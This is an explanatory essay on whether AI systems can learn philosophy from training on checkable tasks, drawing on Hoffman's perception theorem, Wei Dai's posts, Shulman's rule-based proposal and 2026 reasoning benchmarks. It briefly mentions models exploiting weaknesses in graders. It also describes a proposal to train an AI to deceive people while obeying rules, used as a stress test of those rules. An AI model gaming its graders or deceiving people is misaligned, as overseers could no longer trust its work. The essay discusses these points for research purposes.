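Human philosophy seems to be a side effect of evolution, which favoured a broader ability to reason that people later applied to philosophical questions. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a person can take either a closed box or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. People who take only the closed box nearly always get the million, but the contents are already fixed when they choose, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that answering this problem correctly never made anyone more likely to pass on their genes.

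The same could happen in AI training. If a model uses one general ability for many tasks, a flaw in that ability causes errors in many of them, so training has many chances to correct it. For example, a habit of looking for exceptions helps with equations, computer programs and moral principles.

How much this helps depends on whether the faculty is general. Suppose training covers fifty kinds of problem equally often, and on each kind the model fails to look for exceptions in half its attempts, and those attempts succeed 4 percentage points less often than the rest. If a single parameter controls the habit on every kind of problem, the training pressure against it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.01. If each kind has its own parameter, each gets a fiftieth of that pressure, or 0.0002. A separate parameter for philosophy, where nothing earns a reward, gets none.

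Real models seem to apply what they learn to some similar problems but not others. KataGo treated rings that look alike to a person as different problems, and Jev got the famous conjunction problem right but an adapted version wrong. But a model trained on one set of stories about belief also improved on another set.

The human example is also less encouraging than it looks. Natural selection may have given people the ability to argue about Newcomb's problem, but philosophers still disagree about the answer. Much of what they do agree on came from combining that ability with centuries of writing and criticism.

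Bentham's Bulldog replies that people know many things nobody can verify, for example that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. On the website of Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, a reader objected that this knowledge comes from physics. Astronomers tested a theory on things they could see, and the theory implies that nothing special happens at the edge of what we can see. The reader thinks ethics works the same way. Testing a theory on checkable questions is one way to answer uncheckable ones, but the theory must cover both. Newcomb's problem has no such theory, since people who disagree about it can agree on every fact about the boxes and the predictor.

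### Fitness, truth and changing goals

Perception research has a formal version of this dispute. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that selection for useful perceptions generally doesn't produce accurate ones. Their "fitness beats truth" theorem compares two strategies for an organism choosing between options it knows only through its senses. Under the *truth* strategy, the organism works out the most probable state of the world behind each sensation, then picks the option whose most probable state is worth the most. Under the *fitness* strategy, it picks the option whose sensation has the highest average payoff.

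Suppose that, judging by its appearance, one berry patch has a 60 percent chance of being worth 5 units and a 40 percent chance of being empty, while a second patch is certainly worth 4. A forager using the truth strategy goes to the first patch because it is probably worth 5. A forager using the fitness strategy goes to the second because the first is worth only 3 on average.

Hoffman and colleagues prove that if every way of assigning payoffs to states of the world is equally likely, then:

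chance that fitness strictly beats truth ≥ (n − 3) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of different sensations the organism can have. With 10 sensations the chance is at least 78 percent, and with 100 it is at least 98 percent.

The result depends heavily on how the theorem defines the truth strategy, which discards its uncertainty before choosing. An organism that kept accurate estimates of all the probabilities and weighted the payoffs by them would also go to the second patch. The theorem assumes that payoffs are unrelated to the structure of the world, so a little more water is no more likely to have a similar value than a completely different amount. It also gives the organism only one set of payoffs to adapt to.

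Marlene Berke and colleagues at Yale changed that last assumption. They simulated the evolution of agents whose goals varied but whose perception could not adjust to each goal. As the number of goals grew, the agents evolved more accurate perception.

An organism can safely see two states of the world as the same only if the difference doesn't matter for any of its goals. Too little salt and too much salt are both bad to eat, so an animal that uses salt only as food could treat them as the same, but an animal that also preserves meat with salt must tell them apart. If the difference between two states has an even chance of not mattering for each goal, and the goals are independent, the chance that it matters for none of k goals is 1/2ᵏ, which is one half for one goal and about one in a thousand for ten.

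Like Berke's agents, a language model uses one network for a huge number of tasks. But it reads the request before it answers, so it can behave differently on different kinds of task, which the agents' simulated perception couldn't do. More importantly, a question that earns no reward doesn't add to the goals the model is trained to meet. A model trained on a thousand mathematical goals may still be unable to make a distinction that matters only in philosophy.

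### Consistent but wrong

Even if reasoning is a general ability, and training on checkable tasks makes a model a very careful reasoner, the model could still be wrong about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reflection may only make beliefs consistent with one another, so someone who starts with mistaken beliefs would remain mistaken.

A model might give claim A a probability of 60 percent and the claim "A and B" a probability of 70 percent. This is the conjunction fallacy, and the model can fix it by lowering the second number to 60 or less, or by raising the first to 70 or more. Either change makes the two probabilities consistent, but if A is false, raising the first also takes the model further from the truth. The model can't decide between the two changes from the rules of probability alone.

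Starting points cause less trouble in algebra because everyone accepts them and anyone can test the result. A person who divides by x and misses the solution x = 0 can substitute zero into the original equation and see that it works. Someone who starts with a mistaken view about whose suffering matters has no similar way to check it.

### Why philosophy might fall behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has worried for years that AI will advance faster in technology than in philosophy. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he compares philosophy with an old weakness of image generators, which could paint a beautiful landscape but gave people six fingers. Hands were hard partly because good examples made up a small share of the training data, as they do for philosophy. But he thinks philosophy lacks the advantages developers had with hands: they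 could always photograph more, they understood how hands work, and anyone could see at a glance whether a picture was right.

In a later update he reported that generated hands had become much better. However, when he showed four leading models of the time a picture of hands with eight fingers in total, three counted ten and one counted twelve. So feedback had fixed the thing that people complained about, while a closely related error remained. (Those models are now well over a year old.)

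A commenter asked why AI systems wouldn't learn philosophical skill by default from the existing literature and human ratings. The commenter argued that people won't hand power to AI systems they can see are incompetent, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Wei Dai answered that he was very uncertain, which left plenty of room for risk. He expects new technology to arrive faster than the wisdom to handle it. People might, for instance, use it to make their present values permanent, which would be harder to undo than a bad economic policy, from which a society can usually recover.

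The comparison with mathematics also depends on people being able to recognise bad philosophy. Another commenter pointed out that good examples of hands exist and the only difficulty is collecting them, whereas people may not agree on which examples of philosophy are good.

Someone replying to another of Wei Dai's posts, *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, doubted that more abstract thinking is the answer. They argued that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and that building an institution or a company teaches more. When Wei Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had clarified that way, they offered practical decisions and their own values as examples, which are quite different from abstract questions like Newcomb's problem. But if the general point is right, it makes the problem worse for AI, because a model reasoning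 about an uncheckable question has no contact with reality to correct it either.

Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, gives a reason to expect AI progress on checkable and uncheckable questions to stay closer together. He defines philosophical reasoning as finding new concepts that divide some part of the world into pieces people can study separately. Scientists also do this when they found a new field or replace a failing theory. For example, chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but it needed positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals, and they eventually had to find better concepts. On this view, an AI that could do that kind of science would already have the central skill of philosophy. Most problems with an answer key don't require this skill, because they can be solved with concepts that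 people have already supplied.

### Reasons for qualified optimism

Bentham's Bulldog gives roughly 60 percent odds that the world could, in principle, build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if such systems can't be built, Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to get closer to the right answers than people do. Philosophy needs few physical experiments, so progress could be quick. Developers can aim directly for philosophical skill, which evolution never did. Very capable AI systems could also help design better ways to train their successors.

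One of the essay's proposals is that philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their arguments, regardless of the conclusions, until the systems reason somewhat better than the philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if a grader can recognise philosophy better than its own. A reader of the essay didn't find that obvious, and Fin Moorhouse, the host of Forethought's podcast, doubted on the show that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Graders also have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit. If an early generation mistakes fluent writing for good argument, it will train the next one to write fluently.

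The essay also considers a proposal, arguably the most promising, that the researcher Carl Shulman described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. It builds on Anthropic's *constitutional AI*, in which developers write rules in ordinary language and a model judges whether answers follow them. Shulman's rules would be about reasoning. One might tell the model to state its hypothesis before looking at the data, and another to ask whether it would accept the same argument if the conclusion favoured the other political side.

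Researchers would then measure which sets of rules give the most accurate answers to questions with known answers. They would prefer a small, simple set, because a huge one could contain the answers themselves. They would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and tighten the rules until it could no longer do so. Finally, they would apply the resulting rules to questions without known answers.

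Shulman gives an example of a rule that has already worked. Only about half of the studies in prestigious scientific journals may replicate. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result, and those studies replicate about as often as expected from their statistics. Wei Dai's *Philosophy as meta problem solving* makes a similar case for working on methods. Philosophy is extremely slow, so it has been most useful for finding faster methods, such as those of science, rather than for solving scientific problems one at a time.

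Methods that work on checkable questions may be the wrong ones for questions that can't be checked. In physics, a method that gives intuition almost no weight would do better than one that relies on it heavily, because everyday intuitions about motion and time are often wrong. But in ethics, intuitions may be the only evidence there is, and the first method would discard them. As with shortcuts, testing on more questions with known answers can't distinguish two methods that agree on all of them. If the methods disagree, the one that gets more answers right may still be worse at philosophy.

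Bentham's Bulldog accepts this objection but thinks nothing else would get us closer. One reader of the essay disagreed, because people can also consider whether the rules are plausible in themselves and adjust for known differences between fields. A reply suggested adding philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. Both suggestions would help, but they reintroduce the human judgement that the proposal was meant to constrain.

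Long-range strategy is also hard to test because the world economy has only one history, whereas a program can learn from millions of separate games of Go. Shulman suggests testing methods on hard historical forecasts, such as whether an AI given only what people knew in 1900 could predict quantum mechanics. But few tests of this kind are independent. Once developers have adjusted a model using the right answer about quantum mechanics, they have also given it a hint about nuclear weapons.

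### What transfers from mathematics

Experiments can show how far skills spread between subjects, although most don't test anything close to philosophy. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had gained little in other fields. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other subjects, while supervised training often made the model worse at general tasks.

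That is evidence against the idea that a model's reasoning improves separately in each subject. But the other subjects included programming, science questions and planning, which mostly have answers that a program can check. Training that helps with one kind of checkable question may help with another kind without helping with questions whose answers cannot be checked.

Developers can also try to reward hard-to-check work directly. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) extended rubric training to medicine and science, and the resulting model did better on a medical test than one trained on a judge's overall ratings. That test also used rubrics, written by doctors, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to meet standards that experts can write down. Where experts disagree about the standards, as in much of philosophy, training on a rubric rewards the model for agreeing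 with whoever wrote it.

### Judging arguments and proposals

A newer set of tests comes closer to the question. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, measured reasoning about matters where evidence is thin and people have to rely on argument. Their index has three parts:

| Part | What the model does | Share of index |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk | 60% |
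| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences, which should be consistent | 20% |
| DTBench | Answers questions about choices involving near copies of itself or accurate predictions of its behaviour | 20% |

Random guessing scores zero. The best possible score is about 91 rather than 100, because the human ratings in LMCA are too noisy for even an ideal judge to match perfectly. In August 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

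Developers greatly expanded training on checkable answers over the same period, so the rise fits the idea that the benefits of this training spread to questions that cannot be checked. The rise doesn't establish this, because developers also changed the size of their models, the training text and the use of human ratings. Comparing copies of one model, as in the experiment suggested for anchoring, would be a stronger test.

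The parts also measure different things. DTBench has many problems like Newcomb's, and Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, answered 98 percent of its questions correctly. But another 130 questions, about which attitudes a model takes in decision theory, don't count towards the index, so a high score doesn't show whether a model favours the right theory. ACCoRD measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong, though even the best models score well below perfect. LMCA comes closest to measuring whether a model can judge if an argument is good, but the same researcher rated nearly all of its 1,461 arguments. Other experts agreed with one another much more than models agreed with people, so the ratings reflect more than one person's taste, but they are still human opinions.

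In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The right answer was the one experienced researchers preferred with strong confidence after discussing their disagreements. Baig and colleagues estimate that, on the 92 pairs, another researcher would agree with these answers 77 percent of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, and Opus 5 did about as well as a coin toss.

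The model with the best score for judging arguments showed almost no ability to judge research proposals. If both tasks relied on the same ability, the two results should be closer. However, the margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so this comparison is only suggestive. The proposal test also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, not how the research turned out, and the researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before discussion.

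Fable 5 scored 69 percent when the two proposals answered different questions, and did worse when they answered the same one. In those cases it seemed to put too much weight on how closely each proposal answered the question and too little on whether the research was worthwhile. This looks like a recognisable flaw, and training may well have encouraged it, because nearly everything a model practises on rewards answering the question it was asked. Fable 5 also did worse when it thought less, scoring only 48 percent, whereas extra thinking did little to reduce the biases in Kraishan's management scenarios.

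### Choosing experiments

Models look much stronger when they are judged by the results of their choices. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding AI wrote and ran the code every time. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, to work with the same coding AI. They compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

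They measured how much computing each side needed to reach the same result:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed / computing the model needed

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), so it matched the best expert with less than half the compute. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results still doubles about every 14.6 months.

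Jaffe and Sherburn note that developers may not yet train for this skill directly. If they don't, the improvement is a side effect of other training, as the general-faculty argument predicts. But it didn't require much generalization, because the problems closely resemble the programming and machine-learning tasks that developers do train on, and the researchers deliberately made them easy to score, with results usually available in under ten minutes. The models also didn't choose which problems were worth solving, which is the part of research that TASTE comes closer to testing.

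Jaffe and Sherburn hid how they would score the result on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall is statistically reliable. The lower figures may also be unfair to the models, because the experts could see the scores while they worked. Both models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data resembling what it guessed the hidden test would contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, which often predicted the real score badly. This is probably the best evidence so far of what happens as feedback becomes weaker, but these problems still had a clear score that the models could try to guess, and philosophical questions may not have one.

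The models also succeeded without new ideas. Another AI classified 540 of their final solutions and about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts, and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts' solutions contained no new components either. Combining known methods may be the best use of forty hours of computing. If so, TasteVal gives little practice at the search for new concepts that Ruthenis considers central to philosophy.

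The transcripts show one unsound habit that remained despite this progress. The strongest human researchers first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. Its multiplier was still about 1.7, so mistaking luck for progress can't have harmed it much on problems where the next score arrives within minutes and can correct a bad guess. On a question with no later score, the same mistake would stay in the conclusion.
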